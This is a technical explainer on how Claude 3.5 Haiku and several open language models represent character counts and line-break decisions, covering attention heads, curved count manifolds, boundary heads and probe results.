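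The OV circuit turns the attention pattern into an estimate of the count, using an average token length $\mu_c$ of about four characters. A head that attends to the newline writes in favour of counts around $s_h\mu_c$. A head that no longer attends to it writes in favour of counts around $(s_h + r_h)\mu_c$, because the line must be at least that long. If $p(c)$ stands for a vector that favours counts near $c$, and $a$ is the attention weight on the newline, one can summarise the output as

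$$o_h \approx a\; p(s_h\mu_c) + (1-a)\,\big[\,p\big((s_h+r_h)\mu_c\big) + \text{length correction}\,\big].$$

The length correction depends on whether the tokens the head attends to are longer or shorter than average. Without it, the head would only count tokens.

Two lines from the Gettysburg Address, which Gurnee and colleagues use to illustrate their dataset at a line width of 40 characters, show that the number of tokens alone doesn't determine the number of characters. "Four score and seven years ago our" has 34 characters and "fathers brought forth on this continent," has 40. If each word and the comma are single tokens, both lines have seven tokens, and multiplying by 4.5 characters per token gives about 32 for each. The tokens average 4.9 characters in the first line and 5.7 in the second, so an accurate count has to use token lengths to account for the six-character difference between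 the lines.

Token length can also enter through the QK circuit. Suppose a token of length $\ell_j$ has the score $\ln \ell_j$, so that softmax weights it in proportion to its length, and the newline has the score $\ln N$. After $C$ characters, the newline's weight is

$$a = \frac{N}{N + \sum_j \ell_j} = \frac{N}{N + C},$$

which depends on the number of characters and not on the number of tokens. With $N = 30$, half of the attention has left the newline after 30 characters, however many tokens they take. Most of the heads that Gurnee and colleagues examined do attend more to longer tokens, so part of the length information may already be in the attention weights. The toy counter allows for this possibility too, but nothing shows that Haiku's weights are proportional to length.

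### Head L0H1 step by step

Gurnee and colleagues work through one head in detail, L0H1 (head 1 of layer 0). To find out what it writes, they trained a classification probe for every count from 1 to 150 and combined the probe directions $p_c$ with the head's weights and the average embedding $e_\ell$ of tokens of length $\ell$:

$$p_c^{\top}\, W_{OV}\, e_\ell .$$

A positive value means that attending to tokens of length $\ell$ favours the count $c$, and a negative value means that it disfavours $c$. They did the same for the newline embedding. The calculation uses the model's weights and needs no example text beyond that used for the probes. It uses average embeddings, so a particular token may have a different effect from others of the same length.

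| What L0H1 attends to | Counts it favours | Counts it disfavours |
|---|---|---|
| Newline | 5–20 | 30–80 |
| Other tokens, before the length correction | Around 40 | – |
| Correction for tokens shorter than 4 characters | 10–35 | Above 40 |
| Correction for tokens of 5 characters or more | Above 40 | 10–35 |

L0H1 attends to the newline for roughly the first four tokens of a line, counting the newline itself. The line then has at most three other tokens, which usually total about 15 characters and rarely more than 30, so favouring a count of 5–20 characters is a sensible guess. In the first Gettysburg line, for example, the third word ends at character 14.

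L0H1 then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. Once it no longer attends to the newline, its default estimate is 40 characters, which Gurnee and colleagues explain as about eight tokens of about five characters each, including spaces. The general rule gives similar figures. With $s_h = 4$ and $\mu_c = 4$, the newline estimate is 16, and the default estimate ranges from 32 when $r_h = 4$ to 48 when $r_h = 8$. The explanations use 4, 4.5 and 5 characters per token in different places, so one shouldn't expect the figures to match exactly.

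At this stage, L0H1 lowers its estimate from 40 if it is attending to short words and raises it if they are long. The correction changes sign at around four characters, the median token length. While the head still gives some attention to the newline, its output is a weighted average of what it writes when attending to the newline and what it writes when attending to the words.

If L0H1 divides its attention equally, it writes the average of a vector that favours 5–20 and one that favours about 40. This average need not resemble the vector for a count in between, because on a curved representation the midpoint between two points isn't the point for the count halfway between them. The model needs contributions from other heads to favour 25 or 30 clearly.

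L0H1 also can't count far into a line. After about 12 tokens, or 54 characters, it no longer attends to the newline at all. Its output can then change with the lengths of recent words, but it doesn't distinguish a position 60 characters into the line from one 120 characters in. Heads that attend to the newline for longer have to provide the count for the rest of the line.

L0H1 works only over a short range, but it is precise within that range. If it shifts all its attention away from the newline over four to eight tokens, each token changes its output by about 12 to 25 percent of its output's full range. A single head covering 33 tokens would change its output by only 3 percent per token. This fits a reason Gurnee and colleagues give in their introduction for using several heads, that no single component can vary its output enough for the whole representation.

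The weights also suggest why L0H1 writes along a nearly straight line. Attending to the newline and correcting for short tokens both favour low counts over high ones, while correcting for long tokens does the opposite. After the OV map, the newline, short words and long words therefore lie roughly along one direction, in that order. If a head's sources are collinear, its output stays on one line whatever the attention pattern, so the length correction would mostly move the output along that line. The corresponding vectors can't be exactly parallel, though, because the ranges differ (5–20 and 10–35). Only a measurement on individual texts would show how far the output strays from the line.

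L0H1 differs from the toy counter in what it writes when it attends to the newline. The toy head writes nothing, so its output starts at zero and grows. L0H1 writes one vector when it attends to the newline and a different one when it doesn't, so its path is better described as a segment between two points, neither of which has to be zero.

### Adding up the five heads

Five layer-0 heads matter most for counting characters. Gurnee and colleagues plot four of them individually and omit the fifth, which attends to the previous token, to keep the plot readable. They liken each head's behavior to classification. L0H1, for example, in effect separates tokens near the start of the line from those further along.

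Several coarse classifications can combine into a finer one. Gurnee and colleagues give detailed numbers only for L0H1, so imagine a second head that attends to the newline for 14 tokens and, while it does, favours counts up to about 60. Twelve tokens into a line, L0H1 no longer attends to the newline and favours counts around 40 and above if the words are long. The second head still favours counts below 60, so only counts between about 40 and 60 get support from both.

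To test the actual sum, they added the outputs of the five heads, took the dot product with each of the 150 count probes, and chose the count whose probe gave the highest value. These estimates have an $R^2$ of 0.93. Under the same assumption about the dataset as before, this is a typical error of about nine characters, or two average tokens. Adding six more heads, for a total of 11 across the first two layers, raises the $R^2$ to 0.97.

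The $R^2$ of 0.93 is strong evidence that the five heads carry a usable estimate of position in the line, but weaker evidence that they count characters, because counting tokens alone could do about as well. A counter that ignores token length could estimate position by multiplying the number of tokens by 4.5. If token lengths vary independently with a standard deviation of 2.5 characters, the mean squared error of this estimate after $t$ tokens is $6.25\,t$. A typical token in the dataset is about nine tokens into its line, so the average squared error is about 57, and the $R^2$ is 0.95. With a standard deviation of 3 characters, the $R^2$ is 0.93. The evidence that the heads correct for token length comes from the OV weights and the heads' stronger attention to longer tokens. A direct test would compare lines with the same number of tokens but different numbers of characters.

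The evidence that the summed output is curved comes from a plot, not from the $R^2$. Gurnee and colleagues averaged each head's output at every count over many prompts and projected the averages onto the first three principal components of the count probes. In this projection, each layer-0 head's averages lie along what looks like a ray, and the sum across heads follows a curve.

The plot is better evidence that the sum is curved than that the individual heads' outputs are straight, because it shows only three components. Even six components hold only 82 percent of the variance of the 150 probe directions. A head's output could curve in the fourth or fifth component, or in a direction that the probes don't use, and still look straight in the plot. The curve in the sum is more certain because a path that curves in a projection must also curve in the full space.

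Averaging over prompts also hides much of the length correction. At a given count, some lines contain long words and others short ones, so the corrections partly cancel, and the plotted paths mainly show how attention moves away from the newline. On a single text, each head's output would vary with the words it attends to.

The previous-token head probably contributes little to the shape of the averaged curve. On the first token of a line, the previous token is a newline. Everywhere else it is an ordinary token whose average length hardly depends on the count, so the head's average output should be nearly constant after the start of the line. If so, only four heads shape the curve over most of its length. With one-dimensional outputs, they could fill at most four of the layer-2 curve's six main dimensions there. Layer-1 heads, small bends in the layer-0 outputs, and MLPs could supply the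 remaining dimensions.

Gurnee and colleagues leave MLPs out of this analysis because attention affects the count representation about four times as much. This is a reasonable way to find the main mechanism, but if the two effects simply add, MLPs still contribute about a fifth of the total. The layer-2 curve is made of averaged vectors that have already passed through MLPs, so we can't attribute it to the attention heads alone.

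## What do later layers add to the curve?

Layer 1, the second layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, starts from vectors that already contain a rough character count. Its heads can average vectors that move along a curve, which layer-0 heads can't do because they read only embeddings. Heads in deeper layers compare the count with the line width to compute the number of characters left in the line.

### How a second layer can bend the path

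If we ignore normalisation, a layer-1 head reads the sum of a token's embedding and the outputs of the layer-0 heads and MLP. The average of these sums over all tokens that are $c$ characters into their line is a point $\mu(c)$ on the count curve after layer 0.

Let $M$ be the OV matrix of a layer-1 head. Suppose that at a token with count $v$ the head divides its attention between the previous newline, with weight $a(v)$, and one token $\delta$ characters further back in the same line. If $y_{\text{nl}}$ is the newline's source, the average output is

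$$o(v) = a(v)\, y_{\text{nl}} + \big(1-a(v)\big)\, M\mu(v-\delta),$$

and it changes with the count at the rate

$$o'(v) = a'(v)\,\big[y_{\text{nl}} - M\mu(v-\delta)\big] + \big(1-a(v)\big)\, M\mu'(v-\delta).$$

The first term moves the output towards or away from the newline's source, as in layer 0. The second moves it along a linear image of the layer-0 curve. If the attention weight is constant, only the second term remains, and the head copies that image without bending it further. If both the weight and the source change, the head multiplies one function of the count by another.

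This product can create a bend even when $M$ flattens the layer-0 curve into a straight line. Take $y_{\text{nl}} = (0,1)$, let $v$ run from 0 to 1, let the other source be $(v, 0)$ and let its weight be $v$. The output is then

$$o(v) = (1-v)\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix} + v\begin{pmatrix}v\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}v^2\\ 1-v\end{pmatrix},$$

which is a parabola. At $v = 0.5$ it is 0.18 away from the straight line between its ends. With a constant weight, or with a fixed second source, the path would have been straight.

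Interpretability researchers call this dependence between layers "composition". In V-composition, a head's values contain what an earlier head wrote, as in the second term above. In Q-composition and K-composition, the head's queries or keys contain the earlier output, which therefore affects where the head attends. A layer-1 head could use Q-composition to stop attending to the newline after a certain number of characters. A layer-0 head doesn't have access to the character count, so it has to rely on the number and length of the tokens.

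A second layer doesn't necessarily make the count more precise, because its heads usually average over several tokens, which smooths the curve. If a head spreads its attention evenly over the last 40 characters, and the curve makes one turn per 150 characters in some plane, the average is a circle with 89 percent of the original radius. With three turns per 150 characters, the radius falls to 23 percent. The fast turns separate neighbouring counts, so averaging removes the finest detail first. The OV circuit can enlarge those coordinates again, but it also enlarges the noise in them.

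Averaging several noisy estimates can cancel some of their errors, but the benefit is limited here because the estimates at neighbouring tokens depend on many of the same words.

### Sharpening in layer 1

Gurnee and colleagues plotted the average outputs of Haiku's layer-1 counting heads, as they had for the layer-0 heads. The layer-1 paths are visibly curved, and together they produce a more complex curve. They explain that the individual paths inherit their curvature from layer 0. This is plausible, but by the formula above, some of the curvature could also come from the heads' attention weights changing with the count.

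The estimates also improve. $R^2$ rises from 0.93 with the five main layer-0 heads to 0.97 with 11 heads in the first two layers, so the typical error falls from about nine characters to about six.

The comparison changes both the number of heads and the number of layers. Six extra heads might have improved the estimate even if they had all been in layer 0. To isolate the effect of depth, one could keep the same 11 heads but prevent those in layer 1 from reading the layer-0 count.

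Gurnee and colleagues examined this link through the weights. They repeated the OV calculation described for L0H1, but replaced the average embeddings with count probes from layer 0:

$$\big(p_c^{(1)}\big)^{\top}\, W_{OV}\; p_{c'}^{(0)} .$$

Here $p_{c'}^{(0)}$ is the layer-0 probe for count $c'$, and $p_c^{(1)}$ is the layer-1 probe for count $c$. A positive value means that if the head attends to a token whose vector points towards $c'$, its output favours $c$ at the current token. Evaluating every pair gives a table of how the head converts an old estimate into a new one. In an ideal table, the values would be highest where $c$ is slightly larger than $c'$, because the earlier token is further from the end of the line than the current one.

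They found that layer-1 heads respond both to the lengths of the tokens they attend to and to layer 0's estimate of the count at those tokens. They conclude that these repeated computations "appear responsible" for the sharpening. That caution is appropriate because a probe is the best direction for reading a count, which can differ from the direction in which layer-0 heads write it. The table also shows what a head would write if it attended to a token with a given count, but not how often it attends to such tokens.

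The sharpening continues beyond layer 1. Gurnee and colleagues trained separate count probes after layers 0, 1, 2 and 3 and compared the probes for 30, 60, 90 and 120 characters with those for all other counts. With each layer, the similarity peak around the chosen count gets narrower and the secondary peaks further away get higher. Each probe's receptive field, the range of counts to which it responds, therefore narrows.

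The Fourier account of ringing predicts that these two changes occur together. Giving the fast waves more weight narrows the main peak and strengthens the distant bands, and it also makes the curve bend more.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports that, in all seven open models it tested, a linear probe read the count best at a layer past the first two.

### What MLPs and normalisation can contribute

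Attention isn't the only possible cause of the extra curvature. Suppose the count reaches an MLP along a straight line, $x = a + vu$. Each hidden unit receives a linear function of $v$ and applies the activation function $\varphi$, so the vector after the MLP is

$$a + v\,u + \sum_k w_k\,\varphi(\beta_k v + \gamma_k),$$

plus any constant offset. Here $\beta_k$ and $\gamma_k$ set the slope and threshold of unit $k$, and $w_k$ is the direction in which it writes. This is the same kind of sum that staggered heads produce. For example, a single ReLU unit that switches on at $v = 50$ and writes at right angles to $u$ puts a corner in the path at 50. If it then writes as fast as the original path advances, the corner is 45 degrees. Further units can add more corners or straighten out a bend from an earlier layer.

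Gurnee and colleagues don't say how they measured the fourfold advantage of attention over MLPs, and estimates of how much the MLPs could bend the curve depend on that measure. If the ratio compares variances, MLPs supply a fifth of the combined variance, as estimated earlier. If it compares the sizes of two uncorrelated contributions, they supply only about 6 percent, because variance grows with the square of size.

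On either reading, the MLPs are unlikely to produce the main shape of the curve. But they could supply one of the weaker of its six main dimensions, because a dimension with only a few percent of the variance may matter for separating nearby counts. A single overall ratio can't show whether they do. To find out, one would have to plot the MLPs' average output against the count, subtract it, and see which bends remain.

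The layer-0 MLP also complicates the claim that layer-1 heads get their curvature from layer 0. If the MLP has already curved the count path, a layer-1 head can copy that curve through its OV circuit, and the head's curved output then depends partly on the MLP.

Normalisation can bend a path too, but in a more limited way. A common version, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its $d$ coordinates:

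$$\hat x = \frac{\sqrt d}{\lVert x\rVert}\, x .$$

*Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) shows that RMSNorm moves the vector straight outwards or inwards until it lies on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$. LayerNorm, an older version, first subtracts the mean of the coordinates and then does the same. A learned rescaling of each coordinate usually follows, which stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (Riechers, 2024) describes LayerNorm as a linear projection, a non-linear scaling and an affine map, so only the scaling can bend a line.

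A straight line that doesn't pass through the origin lies in a single plane with the origin. Normalisation keeps the points in that plane but moves them onto a sphere, which turns the line into an arc of less than 180 degrees. Normalisation alone therefore can't turn a straight count path into a helix or add a third dimension to it.

The arc is also shallow if the count makes up only a small part of the vector. Suppose the rest of the vector has length 1 and the count moves the vector along a perpendicular segment from $-0.2$ to $0.2$. Normalisation bends this segment into an arc of 23 degrees. The arc's midpoint is separated from the straight line between its ends by 5 percent of that line's length, compared with 50 percent for a half circle.

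In most current models, normalisation changes what a layer reads but not the running sum in the residual stream. If Haiku follows this design and adds no position vectors to its embeddings, normalisation can't have bent the layer-0 paths. Layer-0 heads read embeddings, and a token's normalised embedding is the same wherever the token occurs in a line. From layer 1 onwards, heads read vectors that contain the count, so normalisation can add some curvature. Gurnee and colleagues discuss normalisation only as a reason why long straight paths are inefficient, and give no figure for its effect on the curve.

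### Comparing the count with the line width

Haiku needs both the line width and the current character count to compute how much room is left on the line. It stores information about the width at the newline tokens, where Gurnee and colleagues found features that respond to the number of characters between one newline and the next. These features divide up the range of widths much as the count features divide up the range of counts.

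A partly different set of heads computes the line width. At an ordinary token, a counting head can use the nearest newline as its attention sink. At a newline, the nearest newline is the current token, and attending to it would give a line length of zero, so the head has to attend to the previous newline.

Gurnee and colleagues leave open how Haiku combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the line width. It might take the longest line so far, or an average that gives more weight to recent lines. In the aluminum prompt, the true width is 50, but the two finished lines have 49 and 47 characters. After "called", at 42 characters, 8 characters remain based on the true width and 5 based on the latest line alone. Either figure leads to the right decision here, since a space and "aluminum" take 9 characters and a space and "tin" take 4.

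The comparison takes place in boundary heads. The query comes from the current token and contains the count $i$. The key comes from a previous newline and contains the width $k$. To see how one head compares them, Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 width probes, multiplied them by the head's key matrix, multiplied the count probes by its query matrix, and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair:

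| Where the probes are compared | Best match for count $i$ | Highest cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Width $k = i$ | About 0.25 |
| Queries and keys of the boundary head | A width slightly above $i$ | About 1 |
| Queries and keys of a random head in the same layer | Almost no pattern | – |

A cosine of 0.25 corresponds to an angle of about 76 degrees, so the two curves occupy largely different directions in the residual stream. Because the query and key matrices are separate, the head can read each curve from its own set of directions and place the first on top of the second. It also shifts one curve along the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Gurnee and colleagues call this twisting. The random-head result shows that moving the vectors into a smaller space doesn't produce this pattern on its own, although it is a single comparison.

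The head's attention to the newline therefore peaks when the count is a few characters short of the width, and the same weights work for lines of 60 and 120 characters. Gurnee and colleagues add that the method should extend to other separators, such as double newlines or vertical bars. The QK circuit determines how close the next separator is, while the OV circuit can separately copy its type.

Ringing carries over into the comparison, so a count far from the boundary can produce a small second peak in the score. Softmax suppresses this peak. For example, suppose the newline scores 8 at the main peak and 1.6 at the second, and all other tokens together have the same weight as one token with a score of 4. The newline then gets 98 percent of the attention at the main peak and 8 percent at the second.

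### Three boundary heads and one curve

In the numbering of Gurnee and colleagues, head 0 is the boundary head whose outputs are similar with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. Its attention to the newline rises and then falls as the end of the line approaches, so its output passes through nearly the same point twice. A later layer could not reliably distinguish the two distances from this output alone. If the rise and fall are symmetrical, attention peaks halfway between them, with 11 characters remaining.

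The model uses other boundary heads with different offsets, so where one head's response is flat, another's is changing. Gurnee and colleagues studied three boundary heads in the same layer and trained probes for the number of characters remaining, $r = k - i$, for values below 40. Head 0's output changes most when $r$ is between 0 and 10 or between 15 and 20, which fits a peak between 10 and 15. Head 1's output changes most between 10 and 20, and head 2's between 5 and 15.

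An invented example shows how this removes the ambiguity. Give each head a bell-shaped response with a standard deviation of five characters, and let heads 0, 1 and 2 peak at 11, 20 and 5 characters remaining:

| Characters remaining | Response of head 0 | Response of head 1 | Response of head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| 17 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

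Head 0 gives the same response in the first and last rows, but heads 1 and 2 don't. If heads 1 and 2 write along directions $u_1$ and $u_2$, the summed output at 17 differs from the summed output at 5 by about $0.82\,u_1 - 0.94\,u_2$. This difference is zero only if $u_1$ and $u_2$ point in the same direction and $u_1$ is about 1.15 times as long as $u_2$.

In Haiku, the three nearly straight outputs add up to a curve with roughly even spacing between successive values of $r$. This curve lies mostly in a plane, even though three one-dimensional outputs could span three dimensions, so their write directions or responses must be close to dependent.

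The boundary heads show straight outputs adding up to a curve more clearly than the layer-0 counters do, because a plane that holds 92 percent of the variance leaves out less than a plot of three components out of six or more. Gurnee and colleagues say that after finding one boundary head, they predicted that others must exist to supply the curvature, and then found them. They don't describe how specific the prediction was, but a successful prediction supports the explanation better than a description made after seeing all the heads.

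Haiku has several sets of boundary heads in different layers, usually with about three heads in each. In one comparison of three boundary heads, the first lined up each character count with the equal line width, the second with a larger width and the third with a smaller one. The third head's attention peaks only after the line has exceeded the width, but it starts rising earlier, and that rise can help to distinguish one remaining character from three.

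In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found a pattern similar to Haiku's in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, where three heads with overlapping ranges compare a position with a target length.

### Deciding whether the next word fits

Features that detect an approaching boundary appear about a third of the way through Haiku, and they respond the same way regardless of the next word's length. Later features combine the remaining space with the length of the likely next word. Those that predict a line break activate only if the word is too long to fit. Others suppress the break when the word only just fits.

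For the aluminum prompt, Gurnee and colleagues traced these influences with an attribution graph, a diagram of which features raise or lower the activity of which others. The most influential feature in the graph predicts a line break, raising the probability of a newline and lowering that of "aluminum". Its two strongest inputs were a feature that promotes the word "aluminum" and a boundary-detecting feature that one of the boundary heads activates.

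They then examined the geometry behind this decision at about 90 percent of the model's depth. They averaged the vectors for each value of characters remaining, $r$, and for each length of the next token, $\ell$, and plotted both sets of averages for values from 1 to 15. The two sets lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces and are only moderately curved. The characters-remaining path may be flatter than the original count curve because it covers far fewer values.

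If both paths were exactly straight and evenly spaced, the combined vector would be

$$x = b + r\,u + \ell\,w,$$

with perpendicular directions $u$ and $w$ of length one. A linear readout along $u - w$ then gives $r - \ell$ plus a constant. The word fits if $r - \ell \ge 0$, and the line should break if the difference is negative. The flat surface where $r - \ell$ changes sign separates the two cases. With 8 characters left, the difference is $-1$ for a space and "aluminum" and $+4$ for a space and "tin". (Gurnee and colleagues give $r - \ell \ge 0$ as the condition for breaking the line, but that inequality describes a word that fits.)

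Perpendicular directions make this decision easy but aren't necessary. Any two linearly independent directions allow a linear readout of $r - \ell$. Even a single line would work if the two quantities moved the vector in opposite directions, but not if they moved it in the same direction, because 5 characters remaining with a 9-character word would give the same vector as 9 remaining with a 5-character word. Perpendicular directions also let other parts of the network read either quantity without interference from the other.

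Moderate curvature doesn't prevent a linear decision, because only the two paths' positions along the readout direction matter. If both paths advance steadily in that direction, with matching spacing and opposite signs, a plane can still separate the words that fit from those that don't.

On real text, a plane derived from the averages separates positions where a newline belongs from all others with an AUC of 0.91. This means that a randomly chosen newline position scores higher than a randomly chosen other position 91 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The plane captures much of the decision, but it isn't accurate enough to break lines by itself. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 90 percent of the line breaks would also flag about 27 percent of the other positions.

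Part of the error comes from uncertainty about the next word. The averages use the length of the token that actually follows, ignoring newlines, whereas Haiku has to predict that token. The first token of a word can also be much shorter than the whole word, so a long word may seem to fit when it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues accept that Haiku must have some further mechanism for multi-token words.

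Haiku doesn't seem to follow a general rule that gives the newline all the probability of the words that are too long. Under such a rule, the words that fit would keep the same probabilities with or without newlines in the text, and the newline would receive the rest. Researchers compared Haiku's predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without newlines, and the two distributions were quite different.

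## Do other language models build count curves the same way?

Gurnee and colleagues claim that when Haiku counts, the averages for different counts form a curve, individual heads write along nearly straight lines, and these heads' outputs add up to the curve. Anyone can test all three claims on models with public weights, but researchers have mostly tested the first. They have found ordered paths of averages in several of these models, and heads with staggered responses in one. None has added up the outputs of individual heads and compared the sum with the curve.

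Most of this work comes from studies already mentioned. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, a 2026 workshop paper by Chaudhari, adds a study that follows a small model through training.

| Study | Models | Evidence about the curve | Evidence about individual heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Tech | Seven open models | Probes and PCA | None |
| Todd and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Probes, PCA and ablation | None |
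| Bassi and Tomar | Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-4B | Probes, PCA and patching, for variables other than character count | How each head's query matrix changes the averages |
| Dunefsky and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | PCA of keys and queries only | Size of three heads' outputs |
| Chaudhari | A small transformer | Ablation at different stages of training | None |

### Seven open models and one line width

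T-Tech took 1,000 web documents, wrapped them into lines of at most 150 characters, and labelled each token with the number of characters since the last newline. To test behaviour, it checked whether a model's most likely next token contained a newline wherever the wrapped text had one.

OpenAI's GPT-2 models, from 2019, predicted only 12 to 20 percent of these newlines. Pythia, a family of research models, predicted 36 percent at 160 million parameters and 64 percent at 410 million. Google's Gemma-2 and Gemma-3 models predicted 64 to 78 percent, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models predicted 61 to 68 percent, except the smallest, which predicted 39 percent. The largest GPT-2 model did far worse than the much smaller Pythia-410m, so size alone doesn't explain the results. T-Tech suspects that the training data matter more. That is plausible, but the two families also differ in architecture.

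This score counts only missed newlines, so a model that predicted a newline after every word would score 100 percent. Todd and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's first predicted newline came too early on 34 percent of lines in their own test, which used widths of up to 300 characters.

T-Tech then fitted a linear probe for the character count at every layer of seven models. The typical errors in the table are calculated from $R^2$, assuming that tokens are spread evenly along the line.

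| Model | Best layer | $R^2$ at that layer | Typical error in characters | Variance in first three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 16 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 17 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 20 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 22 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 23 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 31 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 35 | 78.8% |

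These probes are much less accurate than the one for Haiku, which had a typical error of about four characters after layer 1. Part of the difference may come from the method. Todd and colleagues report an $R^2$ of 0.86 for the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B, using only counts from 20 to 150.

The probes also give no evidence that the open models take token length into account. Under the assumptions used earlier for Haiku, a counter that ignored token length would reach an $R^2$ of about 0.94 on 150-character lines, which is higher than the $R^2$ for any of the seven models.

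In all seven models, the probe worked best at a layer after the first two. This seems to differ from Haiku, where the first two layers already produce an accurate count, but a count can first appear in an earlier layer than the one where a probe works best. Llama, for example, could form a rough count in its first layer that becomes easier to read by layer 5, much as Haiku's probes keep improving up to layer 3.

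Using a single line width is also a problem. If every line is 150 characters wide, the number of characters remaining is always 150 minus the count, so a probe can't separate the two. A model that computed the remaining space in its middle layers would appear to represent the count best there. Gurnee and colleagues used 28 widths, which separates the two variables. Repeating the T-Tech experiment with several widths would show whether the late peaks reflect the count or the remaining space.

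A more accurate probe for the count doesn't always mean better line-break prediction either. The probe works better on Pythia-160m than on Pythia-410m, but Pythia-160m predicts only about half as many newlines. The probe works poorly on Gemma-3-4B, although all the Gemma-3 models tested predicted at least 64 percent of the newlines. Gemma-3-4B might store the count in a form that linear regression recovers poorly, or rely mainly on some other cue.

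### How curved are the open models' paths?

In Llama-3.1-8B, three principal components capture 97 percent of the variance between the count averages, and six capture 98 percent. Reaching 95 percent in Haiku took six. T-Tech found smooth, ordered paths in the first three components of the stronger models, but less consistent patterns in the next three. The open models' curves therefore seem to occupy fewer dimensions than Haiku's, or their finer bends may be too weak to distinguish from noise in the averages.

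A model can have a high share of variance in three components and still separate the counts poorly. Gemma-3-4B has the highest share in the table and the second-worst probe, because PCA on averages ignores how widely individual tokens scatter around them. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for a different task, in which a Qwen and a Gemma model count up to ten items in a long text. Three components held about 98 percent of the variance between the averages, but assigning individual vectors to the nearest average gave the correct number only 46 percent of the time in Qwen and 40 percent in Gemma, where chance is 10 percent.

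To measure rotation, T-Tech calculated the angle of each average around the centre of the plane formed by the first two components. The angle moved in the same direction at 99 percent of steps in Llama-3.1-8B, 98 percent in Qwen3-8B, 80 percent in Gemma-2-9B and 58 percent in GPT-2, which is close to chance. Whether the rotation is clockwise or anticlockwise has no meaning, because PCA leaves the sign of each component arbitrary, and flipping one sign reverses the rotation. T-Tech nevertheless describes it as a difference between models, since Llama and Qwen turned anticlockwise and Gemma-2 clockwise.

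The fitted period, the number of characters per full turn, was about 155 in all three of these stronger models. (T-Tech gives it in tokens, but its positions are characters.) However, the data cover only 150 positions, so none of the paths completes a fitted turn. T-Tech also notes that 155 is close to the line length in the experiment.

An experiment by Todd and colleagues suggests that the curve doesn't repeat with this period on longer lines. Their ideal helix, which also has a period of 155 characters, fitted Llama's vectors well for counts from 20 to 150. For counts from 20 to 300, it explained only 18 percent of the variance, because the vectors' path didn't make a second turn. They had fitted the three helix coordinates on lines of up to 150 characters, so a second turn could still occur in other dimensions. Fitting the period on lines of 80 characters would help to show where it comes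 from. If it stayed near 155, it would be a property of the model, but if it fell to about 80, it would mostly reflect the range of counts used in the PCA.

Sparse features give independent evidence of a curve. T-Tech examined publicly available sparse autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2 and selected the features whose average activity varied most with the count. Many respond to a limited range of counts. For example, one Llama feature peaks near 62 characters and one Gemma feature near 69. In all three models, the peaks of the top 20 features cover almost the whole line, which resembles the tiling in Haiku. GPT-2's features are less clean. Projecting Llama's and Gemma's averages onto the space spanned by the selected features left the paths nearly unchanged in the first five components.

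T-Tech also found that the automatically generated descriptions of these features often sounded plausible but left out their role in tracking position. Someone searching for counting features by description alone could therefore overlook them.

None of this shows where the curves come from. T-Tech didn't separate the contributions of attention heads from those of MLPs, or of one head from another, and made no interventions. The same curve could come from five staggered heads, from one head with several sources, or from an MLP.

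### When one component holds 90 percent of the variance

Bassi and Tomar looked for similar geometry in other ordered variables. These were the nesting depth of brackets (0 to 10), the indentation level of Python code (0 to 5), the row and column of a table cell, and the number of digits in a number, which they call numeric magnitude.

For bracket depth and table columns, the first principal component explained more than 90 percent of the variance between averages in the middle and later layers of all three models. Bassi and Tomar say that this replicates the curved one-dimensional manifold in Haiku. But Haiku's manifold is one-dimensional only in its intrinsic dimension, since the curve bends through several dimensions of the surrounding space. A single component that explains over 90 percent of the variance suggests that the path in these models is nearly straight.

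Having 90 percent of the variance in one component doesn't prove that the path is straight. An evenly spaced arc of a circle keeps at least that much in one component until it spans about 140 degrees. To distinguish an arc from a noisy line, one has to check whether the remaining variance changes smoothly with the variable. The second component rises and then falls along an arc but has no pattern along a noisy line.

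Brackets have a simpler explanation than either. In layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B, the average for depth 0 points in a direction of its own, and the averages for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. One distant point and one tight cluster always produce a dominant first principal component, whatever the order within the cluster. If ten averages each lie one unit from their common centre, in unrelated directions, and an eleventh lies ten units from that centre, the first component holds about 90 percent of the variance, even though the ten averages have no order.

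The probe results fit this explanation. Probes identified the bracket depth at least 99 percent of the time on the training data, but only 53 to 57 percent of the time on new data. Bassi and Tomar acknowledge this overfitting. The model's vectors therefore separate "inside brackets" from "outside brackets" more clearly than they separate a depth of six from a depth of seven.

The other variables occupied more dimensions. Capturing 90 percent of the variance took two or three components for indentation, one to four for table rows, and four or five for numeric magnitude. The averages for numeric magnitude showed no clear order in the PCA plot, even though a linear probe predicted it with an $R^2$ of 0.54 to 0.69.

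### Twist and ordinality

To examine attention heads, Bassi and Tomar multiplied each average by a head's query matrix, giving $q_v = W_Q\,\mu(v)$. They then compared the distances between averages before and after this step, over all pairs of values:

$$\text{twist} = 1 - \operatorname{corr}\big(\lVert\mu(u)-\mu(v)\rVert,\ \lVert q_u-q_v\rVert\big).$$

The twist is zero if the query matrix keeps all distances in proportion, and it grows as the matrix changes which values are close together. A separate score, ordinality, is the absolute rank correlation between the values and their positions along the first principal component of the queries. It is 1 when the values are in perfect order along that component, forwards or backwards.

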